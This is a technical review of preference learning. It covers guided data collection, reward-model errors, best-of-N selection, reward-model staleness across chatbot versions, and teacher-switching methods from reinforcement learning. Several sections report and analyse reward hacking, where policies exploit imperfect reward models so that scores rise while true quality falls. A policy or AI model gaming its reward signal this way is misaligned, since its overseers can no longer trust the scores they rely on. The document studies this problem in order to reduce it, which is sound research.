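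Regret depends on the whole policy, including how it divides probability among responses it rarely gives. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead asked how quickly the fitted reward identifies the single best response to each prompt. By that measure, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. An offline learner's expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

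The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by some minimum margin, for every reward function the learner might fit. Kang argues that people can't reliably notice very small differences anyway, but the condition is demanding for text, where changing one word can give an equally good answer. Kang's simulation had six possible responses and used a problem chosen to have a margin of at least 0.2. The cumulative loss levelled off after about 100 rounds.

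Rare responses slow learning here too. The exponential rate depends on the square of how much a wrong reward function worsens the fit to pairs from the reference policy. If the wrong function differs from the true one only on a response that appears in one sample in 1,000, the rate could be roughly a million times lower than for a response that appears in nearly every pair. The number of labels needed then depends mostly on how often the starting model produces the best response.

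### Where a guide could still help

These results suggest that a guide is most likely to help in the first batches, when the starting model rarely produces good responses. This is an inference, because the theories don't include a guide. It is based on initial coverage being the one limit that on-policy learning can't avoid by improving its own data. Kim and colleagues note that if another language model writes the responses in an offline dataset, that model's coverage replaces the starting model's in their lower bound.

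In the earlier example, suppose a guide policy has a coverage cost of 2,200 instead of 22,000. It could halve the initial error with a tenth of the labels. After that first batch, the learned policy's own coverage cost is 148, so it is already better than the guide for collecting data. Two more batches of the same reduced size, collected without the guide, would bring the error to about 0.2. The whole run would use 0.3 of a full batch, compared with 1.2 if the first batch were unguided.

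Re-ranking could bring a similar benefit if the guide recognises the rare responses. When a good response appears once in 22,000 samples, choosing the best of 32 could put it in about one selection in 690. This requires more generation but less labelling. However, developers know least about which guide to trust during the first batches, because win rates are still based on few comparisons.

The T5 summarisation results don't fully fit this inference. With DPO and IPO, the guided policy's lead grew over the three rounds, whereas the unguided policy should have caught up if guidance helped only at the start. A longer run might still have closed the gap. Re-ranking can also stay useful later in a run because it selects from the current policy's samples.

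A direct test would start several runs from the same model and use the guide in the first batch only, in later batches only, throughout, or never. Each run would continue until people preferred its responses to a fixed baseline's at a set rate, and the researchers would compare how many labels each run needed. They should also include a run whose first batch is unguided but deliberately varied, since variety alone might explain the benefit. Before training, they could sample many responses to each prompt and have people estimate how often the starting model gives a good one. If the inference is right, early guidance should save the most labels on prompts where good responses are rare, and late guidance should save few. Equal savings from early and late guidance, or savings unrelated to how rare good responses are, would be evidence against the inference.

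## When imperfect feedback helps and when it misleads

Using an imperfect reward model to select which responses people compare can cause selection error by leaving out good responses. If the model's scores also determine which response wins, its mistakes become label error.

### A guide that favours length

Suppose a guide prefers longer answers and treats all long answers alike. For a factual question, a short, accurate answer has a true reward of 2, a long, accurate one 1, and a long, wrong one 0. The learned policy writes these 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. The table shows what 10,000 comparisons would contain on average.

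| Who labels, and what they compare | Short answer against long | Short answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| People, two random samples | 3,200 | 2,640 |
| People, guide's best of 4 and a random sample | 2,010 | 1,660 |
| People, two separate best-of-4 picks | 32 | 26 |
| The guide, two random samples | 3,200 | 0 |

An imperfect reward model may prefer long answers even when the best answers are short. If that model labels the comparisons as well as guiding data collection, it will mark every long answer as better than every short one. The policy then learns to rank the best answers lowest, and more labels from the same model reinforce the error.

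When people supply the labels, short answers win about 82% of the time no matter how the guide selects the pairs. But if the guide picks both responses, only 32 comparisons pair a short answer with a long one, and each may come from a different prompt. The policy learns to prefer long, accurate answers to long, wrong ones but learns almost nothing about short ones. This is an extreme case of the low connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

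Huang and colleagues' win-rate method limits the damage by pairing the guide's pick with an ordinary sample from the learned policy, which keeps 2,010 of the 3,200 useful comparisons.

### Pushing harder on an imperfect score

Choosing the highest-scoring response from a large batch tends to select one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As the number of samples grows, the score of the selected response keeps rising, but its true reward can peak and then fall, a decline known as reward hacking.

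Their simplest example has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true reward is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$, where $x$ is the score, so it rises until the score reaches 0.92 and then drops to zero. The average true reward of the best of $n$ samples is

$$\frac{n}{C(n+12)(n+13)}, \qquad C \approx 0.029.$$

The quality of the selected response is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.50 for the best of 4 and 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13. It then falls to 0.55 for the best of 32 and 0.32 for the best of 80. Beyond 156 samples, selection gives worse responses than picking one at random.

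Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who sees an improvement from one sample to four therefore can't assume that 32 samples will be better still. But once the true reward has risen and started to fall, drawing more samples will only lower it further.

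One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between score and true reward at the top of the range. Best-of-N performed worse even when only the top 5% of summaries had misleading scores. With about 50 or more samples, a gentler selection method achieved a 10% higher expected reward than best-of-N.

They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, using 10,000 to 80,000 pairs with either clean labels or labels with 25% noise. True reward again peaked and then fell in some runs with noisy labels. When a reward model disagreed with the true reward throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

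More data can make up for random noise of this kind. If clean labels are always correct, flipping a quarter of them at random cuts the information in each from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits, so 80,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 15,000 clean ones.

In guided collection, selecting less strictly by reward score can reduce the number of labels wasted on overrated responses and keep low-scoring ones in the data. In soft best-of-n, a response's chance of selection rises with its score, but any of the $n$ samples can be selected. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. When it draws four on average, it draws only one about 5% of the time and keeps that one whatever its score.

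Best-of-Poisson also closely approximates the policy that would be optimal if the reward were the score's percentile rank. At equal average scores, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 higher than the optimal policy's. A developer could use it to imitate a guide policy without a training run, but would still need some true rewards to choose the selection strength, or at least human comparisons between the guide's picks and random samples at several batch sizes.

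### Agreement near the base policy

Reward models usually agree with people on ordinary responses, because developers build and test them on such responses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this fact. In the paper, a proxy is a reward function whose scores correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in preference learning is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

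One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. The correlation broke down when the researchers trained a policy to maximise speed, and the true reward fell below the base policy's. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF.

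Under this definition, the proxy can be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, required a proxy that no amount of optimisation could exploit, which only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfied.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy improves the true reward if a strong enough penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. They recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of KL, because chi-squared rises more sharply when a policy makes rare behaviour common.

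The same reasoning gives a worst case for best-of-N selection. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true reward on ordinary samples, $g$ the amount by which selection raises the average score, and $\chi^2$ the chi-squared divergence of the selected responses from ordinary ones. Measured in standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

$$\rho g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\chi^2-g^2)}.$$

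The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve. "Scattered errors" means that the guide's mistakes are unrelated to its scores.

| Samples | $\rho = 0.9$, scattered errors | $\rho = 0.9$, worst case | $\rho = 0.5$, scattered errors | $\rho = 0.5$, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.25 |
| 32 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 1.03 | −1.83 |
| 100 | 2.26 | −0.60 | 1.25 | −4.42 |

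With a correlation of 0.9, selecting the best of 8 is safe even in the worst case, but selecting the best of 100 could be worse than not selecting at all. With a correlation of 0.5, only small batches are safe. In the worst case, the guide's errors are concentrated in the responses it scores highest, where they barely lower the overall correlation. Before using large batches, a developer should therefore have people check the guide's top picks as well as a random sample of responses.

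### Overoptimisation across training rounds

Developers often respond to reward hacking by collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this over four rounds. In each round, a large reward model stood in for the human judge and labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a small reward model and trained a policy against it.

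In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at that distance. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. The penalty strength was only 0.0001, so these policies probably drifted further than most developers would allow.

Training the reward model on the pairs from every round worked best, though part of this advantage came from having more data. Training on only the latest 1,000 pairs also did better than the first round, which used the same number, so newer pairs helped even without more data. Averaging the scores of old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one alone.

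Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, the damage carried over. Average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. By then the policy's responses had become much less varied, so training had little variety to learn from.

Even updating the reward model frequently may not prevent a collapse. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods got sharply worse after some number of batches. They avoided this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which reinforced each sampled response slightly more than its score alone would.

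All these policies were trained directly on a reward model's scores. A reward model that only selects responses for people to judge has less influence on the policy, because the policy moves towards high-scoring responses only when people prefer them too. None of these experiments measured how much this reduces the harm.

### How a fixed model goes stale

A reward model with limited flexibility can't fit every response equally well, so it fits best where its training data are densest. When the policy starts writing different responses, the reward model fits them less well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that training can then fail to find the best policy, even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses.

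*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta kept adding new human comparisons and retraining its reward models. The table shows how often four of these reward models picked the response that annotators preferred in existing conversations.

| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data pooled |
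|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

Accuracy on the pooled data rose from 65.2% to 74.6%. The September model did well on its own batch, but its accuracy dropped to 56–58% on later batches. On conversations that annotators held with the chatbot themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

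Age alone doesn't explain the drop. The September model never got much worse after October, and it slightly outperformed the October model on the December batch. Even the November model reached only 61.9% on that batch, and training on December data added another 12 points. Pooled accuracy therefore rose mostly because the later models had trained on more of the batches in the pool. The rise doesn't show that they would be equally accurate on the next batch.

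The low scores on new batches may also understate the models' skill. In a separate test where three annotators judged each pair, noisy labels hid most of a trained reward model's improvement over an untrained one. The trained model scored 60.2% and the untrained one 59.0% against one annotator's label chosen at random, but they scored 71.0% and 66.8% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

These results suggest that a fixed guide's accuracy on last month's comparisons may not carry over to this month's. They don't show how fast a guide would lose accuracy if it were used only to select responses, because the chatbot, its users' requests and some of the questions put to annotators all changed between batches. The team also trained the chatbot to score well on these reward models, which tends to push it towards responses they score incorrectly.

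A rising reward model score can mislead, as it did with version 12 of the chatbot. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When real users tried the new version, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward model win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting and aim for about 60%. This ceiling doesn't apply to win rates based on human judgments.

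The team also removed comparisons whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward superficial features. This reduces length bias in the labels, but removing too many of these pairs would also hide genuine preferences for shorter answers.

A fixed judge doesn't always become less reliable as the policy trains. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge scored 25,600 answers while Qwen3-1.7B trained for 100 steps. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy, with no sign of reward hacking. These questions had an answer key, so the standard for a correct answer didn't change during training. Judgements of tone or usefulness are more likely to shift as the responses change, and a longer run would be a harder test.

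### When cheap labels reduce the need for expert ones

Labels that contain errors can still be useful. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who has many labels from a less reliable source and a few from an expert. In its example, a student doctor and an experienced doctor each advise two patients, both students in their twenties, who report morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor recognises a possible warning sign and orders a blood test. Each doctor gives different advice to a third patient, a teacher with fever and back pain, than to the first two.

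The student's policy is the one that would be optimal for the student's preferences, and the expert's policy is the one that would be optimal for the expert's. Cheap labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed if these two policies meet four conditions.

1. **The same groupings.** The student treats two patients identically exactly when the expert does. Here both doctors put the two headache patients in one group and the teacher in another.
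2. **A wide enough range of advice.** Everything the expert would recommend is something the student would recommend to some patient, even if it is the wrong one.
3. **Few underlying dimensions.** A short list of numbers is enough to describe every pattern of advice, and small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the advice.
4. **A smooth correction.** If the student gives two patients similar advice, the expert's advice to them is also similar. Being slightly wrong about a dose is compatible with this, but erratic or malicious advice isn't.

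Under these conditions, the expert's policy is the student's policy with a small correction in the middle. The developer first uses DPO on the cheap labels to train an encoder, which turns each prompt into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a response. The developer then freezes both, inserts a small adapter between them to change the numbers, and trains only the adapter, using DPO on the expert labels.

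The saving in expert labels comes from having fewer dimensions. The bound on the number of expert labels grows roughly like a large number raised to the power $D$, where $D$ is the length of the list. When learning from expert labels alone, the exponent is instead the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts. If the large number were 10, reducing the exponent from 20 to 3 would shrink this factor from $10^{20}$ to 1,000.

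The bounds are far too large to use for planning. With $D = 3$, an allowed error of 0.1 and every smoothness constant equal to 1, even the improved bound is about ten trillion expert labels. The comparison also assumes that the first stage has learned the encoder and decoder perfectly, and the 2024 paper includes no experiments. The result supports the two-stage design but can't be used to predict how many labels it would save.

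The first condition is also very strict. A language model rarely gives exactly the same distribution of responses to two differently worded prompts, and the theorem doesn't cover prompts that the model treats almost alike. A pure preference for length is likely to fail this condition. If the reference policy answers two questions identically, adding a length preference keeps the answers identical, even when an expert would answer the questions differently.

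Pretraining on cheap labels and using a guide to select responses require different kinds of accuracy. Suppose a student doctor sorts patients into three groups correctly but gives each group a treatment meant for another. The student can be wrong about every patient and still satisfy all four conditions, and a few expert labels would show how to reassign the treatments. If the same student served as a guide, they would keep selecting the wrong treatment for each group, so the expert might never see the right one.

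A rule that only detects misspelled names can help select responses, but it would be useless for pretraining because it gives almost no information about which patients need different advice.

### Weighting labels by competence

Another way to use imperfect labels is to estimate how far to trust the person who gave them. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes warmPref-PS, which starts from an existing set of comparisons and then learns from new feedback. It divides a rater's competence into knowledgeability, which is how close their standards are to the right ones, and deliberateness, which is how consistently they apply their own standards.

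In their model, the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The rater uses slightly wrong weights $\vartheta$ and prefers response $a_0$ to $a_1$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(b\,\vartheta\cdot(a_0-a_1)\big), \qquad \vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, I/\lambda^2).$$

The parameter $b$ measures the rater's deliberateness. A rater with $b = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very high $b$ always follows their own weights. The parameter $\lambda$ measures the rater's knowledgeability, and the typical error in each weight is $1/\lambda$.

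The algorithm combines the old comparisons with a prior distribution over the weights. In each round, it samples a set of weights from the current distribution, chooses the response that looks best under them, and updates the distribution using the feedback. The new feedback consists of numerical scores, so the method would need changes to learn from pairwise comparisons throughout.

More labels can make up for a rater's careless mistakes, but not for the rater's ignorance of the true weights. Even if unlimited comparisons revealed the rater's own weights $\vartheta$ exactly, the learner would get only as much information about each true weight as $\lambda^2$ direct measurements with a noise variance of 1 would provide. This limit is 100 measurements per weight for a rater with $\lambda = 10$ and one for a rater with $\lambda = 1$.

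Agnihotri and colleagues tested the method on small synthetic problems, usually with 10 possible responses, 20 old comparisons and 100 rounds of new feedback. Old comparisons from a mediocre rater cut regret by 25% to 50%, even when there were only five. The method still beat its competitors, but by less, when the algorithm had the wrong value for $b$ or $\lambda$.

These tests provide little evidence about the effect of trusting a bad rater too much. In the test with the wrong $\lambda$, the true value was 1,000, so the rater was almost perfect. The researchers also showed how to estimate $b$ from the old comparisons, but they did so with $\lambda$ set to 10,000. The old comparisons alone aren't enough to estimate $\lambda$, because a consistent rater's choices look the same whether the rater's standards are right or wrong. Estimating $\lambda$ requires some feedback from a more reliable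 source.

The model also assumes that a rater's errors are equally likely in every direction. Raters who all favour longer responses break this assumption, and combining their labels as if their errors were independent would make the algorithm too confident. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) extends competence weighting to preferences between sequences of actions. Regret again fell as the rater's knowledge increased, but the algorithm needs the rater's competence as an input.

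## Switching one state at a time

A guide can stay useful on some prompts long after it has stopped being useful on average. For example, a chatbot might get equal numbers of factual questions and creative writing requests, and people might prefer the guide's response to the learned policy's 70% of the time on factual questions but only 20% of the time on creative requests. The guide's overall win rate would be 45%, so a bandit rule that keeps one win rate per guide would drop it for all prompts after about 400 comparisons, including the factual questions, where it was clearly ahead.

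If the rule tracked a separate win rate for each type of request, with the same bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, it would stop using the guide on creative requests after about 12 comparisons and keep using it on factual questions. The selected responses would then win 60% of their comparisons overall, compared with 45% if the guide were used everywhere and 50% without it.

The global rule can also make the opposite mistake. If 65% of prompts were factual questions, the overall win rate would be 52.5%, and the rule would keep the guide for creative requests too, where it loses four times out of five.

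Averages cause a different problem when a guide re-ranks samples. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a correlation computed over many prompts combines how well the scores track which prompts get good answers with how well they rank the answers to a single prompt. Suppose the guide's score and the true reward each equal the prompt's easiness plus independent random noise, and that the easiness and the two noise terms have the same variance. The overall correlation is 0.5, but the correlation within any one prompt is zero, so best-of-N selection would be no better than a random pick.

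### Letting the teacher act first

Reinforcement learning has an older literature on imperfect teachers, mostly in tasks with many steps, such as balancing a pole or steering a robot arm. At each step, the learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. An imperfect teacher is an existing policy that can act in the same task but isn't optimal.

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) switch from teacher to learner partway through each attempt at the task. In an attempt of $H$ steps, the teacher takes the first $h$ and the learner takes the rest. At first, $h$ is about the number of steps the teacher needs to solve the task, so the learner practises only the ending. Each time the average of recent test scores comes close enough to its previous best, $h$ shrinks and the learner takes over earlier, until it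 performs the whole task.

A combination lock shows why this can help. The learner chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, a single wrong choice ruins the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. A learner that acts at random needs about a million attempts to get the reward once. A teacher that picks the right action 90% of the time reaches the last step in about one attempt in seven, and the learner then has only one choice to get right.

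The guarantee requires the teacher to visit the states that the optimal policy visits. If the optimal policy is never more than $C$ times as likely as the teacher to be in any given state at any given step, the learner's value gap after $T$ attempts is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,\sqrt{S}\,A}{\sqrt T},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The teacher with 90% accuracy has a $C$ of about 7, while a random one has a $C$ of about 500,000. The theorem allows the teacher to choose bad actions as long as it still reaches the right states.

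In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift any object from a bin, and the teacher learned from 20 demonstrations. The jump-started learner succeeded 91% of the time. The same learning algorithm without a jump start never succeeded, even though its training data included the demonstrations. Another method, designed to use demonstrations, succeeded 33% of the time. With 2,000 demonstrations, all three reached 92% or 93%.

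The timing of the switch mattered less than one might expect. A version that chose $h$ at random for each attempt reached 89% with 20 demonstrations. The gradual schedule did clearly better in some maze tasks, scoring 36 against 18 in a large maze with 100,000 recorded steps of earlier data. But in a door-opening task with the same amount of data, the jump start lowered the score from 50 to 29. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a bad enough teacher, such as one that stands still in a maze, can make learning slower than random exploration.

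### The best teacher in each state

When there are several teachers, the one with the highest average reward may be the wrong one to follow. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example in which one teacher always turns left and another always turns right. Each earns a reward of 1/2 on its own. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

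Their algorithm, MAMBA, estimates each teacher's value in each state, meaning the total reward the teacher would collect from there to the end. In every round, the learner acts up to a random step and a randomly chosen teacher finishes the attempt. The rewards from that point on update the estimate for that teacher. The learner then makes a full attempt of its own, and MAMBA scores each of its actions by

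$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s), \qquad f(s) = \max_k V^k(s).$$

Here $V^k(s)$ is the value of teacher $k$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the best teacher would collect 10 from the current state. If an action earns 1 and leads to a state from which some teacher would collect 11, its score is 2, and training makes the action more likely. The best teacher can change from one state to the next, so the standard for scoring actions can change too. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far ahead the comparison extends. At 0 it extends one step, as in the formula, and at 1 the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

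MAMBA's guarantee after $N$ rounds is that the best policy it has produced has an expected value of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\max_k V^k(s_0)\big] + \Delta - \varepsilon - O\!\left(b + \sqrt{\nu/N}\right).$$

The first term uses the best teacher separately for each starting state $s_0$. If one teacher earns 0.7 on one kind of start and 0.2 on the other, and a second teacher does the reverse, each averages 0.45, but this term is 0.7. $\Delta$ is the improvement available from looking ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is any loss from the learner being unable to represent the improved policy. The last term comes from errors in the training signal. More rounds reduce the effect of its variance $\nu$ but not of its bias $b$, so the loss from consistently wrong estimates of the teachers' values remains.

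Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on a pole-balancing task with partly trained teachers that scored between 9 and 87. MAMBA learned faster than both reinforcement learning without a teacher and imitation of the single best teacher, and adding weaker teachers generally helped. When the teachers started out better, adding more eventually slowed learning. MAMBA made eight attempts per round and used four of them to estimate the teachers' values. Over 100 rounds, a single teacher would get about 400 of those estimation attempts, but eight teachers would get only about 50 each.

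### Adding the learner to the candidates

MAMBA measures the learner against the best teacher in each state, even where the learner is better than all of them. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda et al., 2023) adds the learner to the candidates. Its algorithm, Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), imitates a teacher in states where the teacher is better and uses ordinary reinforcement learning where the learner is better than every teacher.

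RPI estimates each value with five neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. To decide who should finish an attempt, it compares an upper estimate for each teacher with a lower estimate for the learner. If a teacher's value is 50 ± 10 and the learner's is 65 ± 8, the teacher continues, because 60 is more than 57. Once the learner's estimate has narrowed to 65 ± 4, its lower estimate is 61, so the learner takes over in that state. TPO also compares upper estimates for its guides with a lower estimate for its distilled policy, but it makes one choice for all prompts.

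A second rule keeps the learner from imitating a teacher until the estimate of that teacher's value is reliable enough. When the candidate with the highest estimated value has an uncertainty above 0.5, RPI trains against the learner's own value instead. An uncertain teacher can still collect data.

RPI's guarantee has the same form as MAMBA's, except that the maximum in the first term also includes the learner from an earlier round. The standard therefore rises once the learner outperforms the teachers in some states, and it never falls below the best teacher's value. Errors in the value estimates still weaken the guarantee.

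On a pole-balancing task, RPI scored 645 with three teachers and below 600 with any one of them. Across eight control tasks, using upper and lower estimates gave results 40% better overall than using the average estimates alone. RPI also beat a method that imitated teachers first and then switched to reinforcement learning in every state at once. Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing local and global switching, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

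### What changes when the task has one step

In preference learning, the prompt is the state and the whole response is usually a single action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that developers draw prompts independently from a fixed dataset, so a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Using a guide on one prompt therefore can't lead the learner into a bad state later, which makes switching simpler than in control tasks.

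It also makes the guarantee for Jump-Start RL empty. Every policy sees the same prompts, so $C$ is 1 for any guide, even a bad one. The difficulty in preference learning is finding good responses, but the theorem places no condition on the guide's actions. A developer could treat each word as a step and let a guide policy write the opening of a response for the learned policy to finish. A reward model that scores only complete responses couldn't serve as this guide by itself. In the T5 experiments, text written by larger models worked less well than re-ranking, which is another reason for caution.

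The ideas in MAMBA and RPI carry over better. A developer can compare the guide with the learned policy on each kind of prompt, keep the learned policy among the candidates, and require stronger evidence before dropping the guide. The main difficulty is estimating how well the guide and the learned policy perform on each kind of prompt.

One attempt at a control task can supply hundreds of rewards, which update the estimated values of all the states visited, while a comparison in preference learning supplies one noisy choice. Control tasks also revisit similar states constantly. Cheng and colleagues' pole-balancing task describes each state with four numbers, so a network can learn from nearby states. Prompts seldom repeat, and two with similar wording may need different answers.

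A fixed teacher's value in a state stays the same as the learner improves, so old attempts remain valid evidence, whereas win rates go out of date with every update.

Researchers who use human preferences in multi-step tasks also have reason to choose data locally. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models judged familiar behaviour reliably but failed on behaviour outside their training data. Failures close to the current policy did the most direct harm because they misdirected its next update. Their method explores poorly sampled regions near the current policy and asks for preferences on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. It improved label efficiency in control tasks without a teacher.

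### Transfer without a KL penalty

Earlier theory on reusing knowledge from one task in another usually required assuming that the tasks were similar in some specific way. Huang and colleagues' bandit example shows why such an assumption is needed. Without a KL penalty, a policy can be almost optimal and still never choose the best action, so a high value in the new task is no evidence that the policy's data will help find that action. Huang and colleagues note that algorithms built on such assumptions also needed elaborate ways to balance good source tasks against exploration. These methods have been difficult to extend beyond problems small enough to list every state.

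In tasks with many steps, copying an action's estimated value from an old task can also mislead the learner. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) traces this problem to the value of what happens after the action. For example, two mazes might be identical except for the location of the exit. The first turn earns the same immediate reward in both, but it could be right in one maze and wrong in the other. The paper's method reweights the old data so that the mismatch between tasks becomes a fixed correction for one step, which the learner can estimate.

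The KL penalty addresses the first problem for each prompt separately, because the value gap equals the KL divergence on each prompt. Preference learning avoids the second problem when each prompt gets one response.

Suppose the guide's value gap is 0.02 on factual questions and 0.20 on creative requests, while the learned policy's is 0.10 on both. If the two types are equally common, the guide's average gap is 0.11, so a global rule follows the learned policy. Following the better policy on each type reduces the average gap from 0.10 to 0.06. Lemma 3.1 limits how far the coverage coefficient can exceed 1, and this change lowers that limit by 40%. The theory therefore supports prompt-level switching in principle, but Huang and colleagues leave it to future work.

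### Routing prompts among reward models

Reward models have different strengths on different prompts. Wu and Lu give an example from the benchmark RewardBench 2, where an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model ranks first overall. It beats the second-placed model, which is nine times as large, on mathematics and safety, but the larger model is better on factual accuracy.

Wu and Lu's router chooses a reward model for each pair of responses. It takes the prompt and both responses as input, since a reward model may be accurate on one pair but not on another pair for the same prompt. Before training the policy, Wu and Lu run every reward model on existing human-labelled pairs and record which models agree with each label. The main part of the router is trained on pairs where one reward model was right and another wrong. It gives each reward model an ability score for the pair, using the Bradley–Terry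 formula usually used to rank responses. A second part predicts whether each reward model will be right, so the router can also learn from pairs on which they all agree.

A developer with old comparisons could also make starting estimates of this kind for guides, to find out where each one tends to be right before paying for new labels. But like LASeR, Wu and Lu's router never switches to unguided collection with human labels.

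Other routers choose which language model answers a prompt, which is closer to choosing between a guide policy and the learned policy. Wu and Lu describe P2L, a 2025 method that learns from sparse human comparisons and can route prompts among hundreds of language models. Such a router would be a prompt-level switching rule if its candidates were guide policies and the learned policy, but it would need frequent retraining because the learned policy keeps changing.

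*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) studies whether the average reward a language model will earn on a prompt can be predicted from the prompt alone. Such a prediction is the one-step counterpart of the value estimates in MAMBA. The rewards come from three small reward models, so using these predictions to choose a guide would require a separate check against human choices. If the rewards came from the guide's own scores, its policy would always look best once the KL penalty is subtracted.

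*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) provides theory for learning from several imperfect sources of preferences. It assumes a limit on how far each source departs from the ideal comparisons in total over a run. Its regret bounds depend on this total, the number of sources and the length of the run. A source that is badly wrong on a tenth of comparisons can have the same total as one that is slightly wrong on all of them, but a developer can gain much from switching by prompt only in the first case. The theory covers only sources that supply labels, not guides.

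### The cost of a win rate for each prompt type

Estimating a win rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 comparisons. Testing four guides therefore takes 384 comparisons for one type of prompt and 19,200 for 50 types, about as many as Asghari and colleagues used in a whole training run. These comparisons also train the policy, but many of them will use an inferior guide.

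The bandit rule doesn't need every estimate to be that precise. It drops a guide with a 20% win rate after about 12 comparisons, so separate win rates require few comparisons when the guide is terrible on some types, but many when the types hardly differ. With 50 separate counts, a guide that wins 44% of the time on every type is fully dropped only after about 13,900 comparisons in total, instead of 278 under the global rule.

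With more types, a good guide is also more likely to drop out of at least one through bad luck. If five straight losses remove a guide, one with a true win rate of 55% has a 2% chance of dropping out with a single count. With 50 types, it has about a 61% chance of dropping out on at least one.

A developer can reduce these problems by combining each type's results with the overall average. Suppose a guide wins 45% of comparisons overall but 7 of its first 10 on one type. If win rates typically differ between types by about 10 percentage points, the best estimate of its win rate on that type is about 52%, because 10 comparisons are weak evidence. If they typically differ by 25 points, as in the example with factual and creative prompts, the estimate is about 64%. Estimating how much the types differ also takes data, but results from every type contribute to it.

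It therefore makes sense to start with a few broad types, such as factual questions, creative writing and mathematics, and to split them further only when the comparisons show a clear difference. The types should reflect where the guide is likely to be right or wrong, which may not depend on the subject of the prompt. A guide that scores longer responses higher may do well on requests for detailed explanations and badly on requests for a short answer, whether the subject is history or programming.
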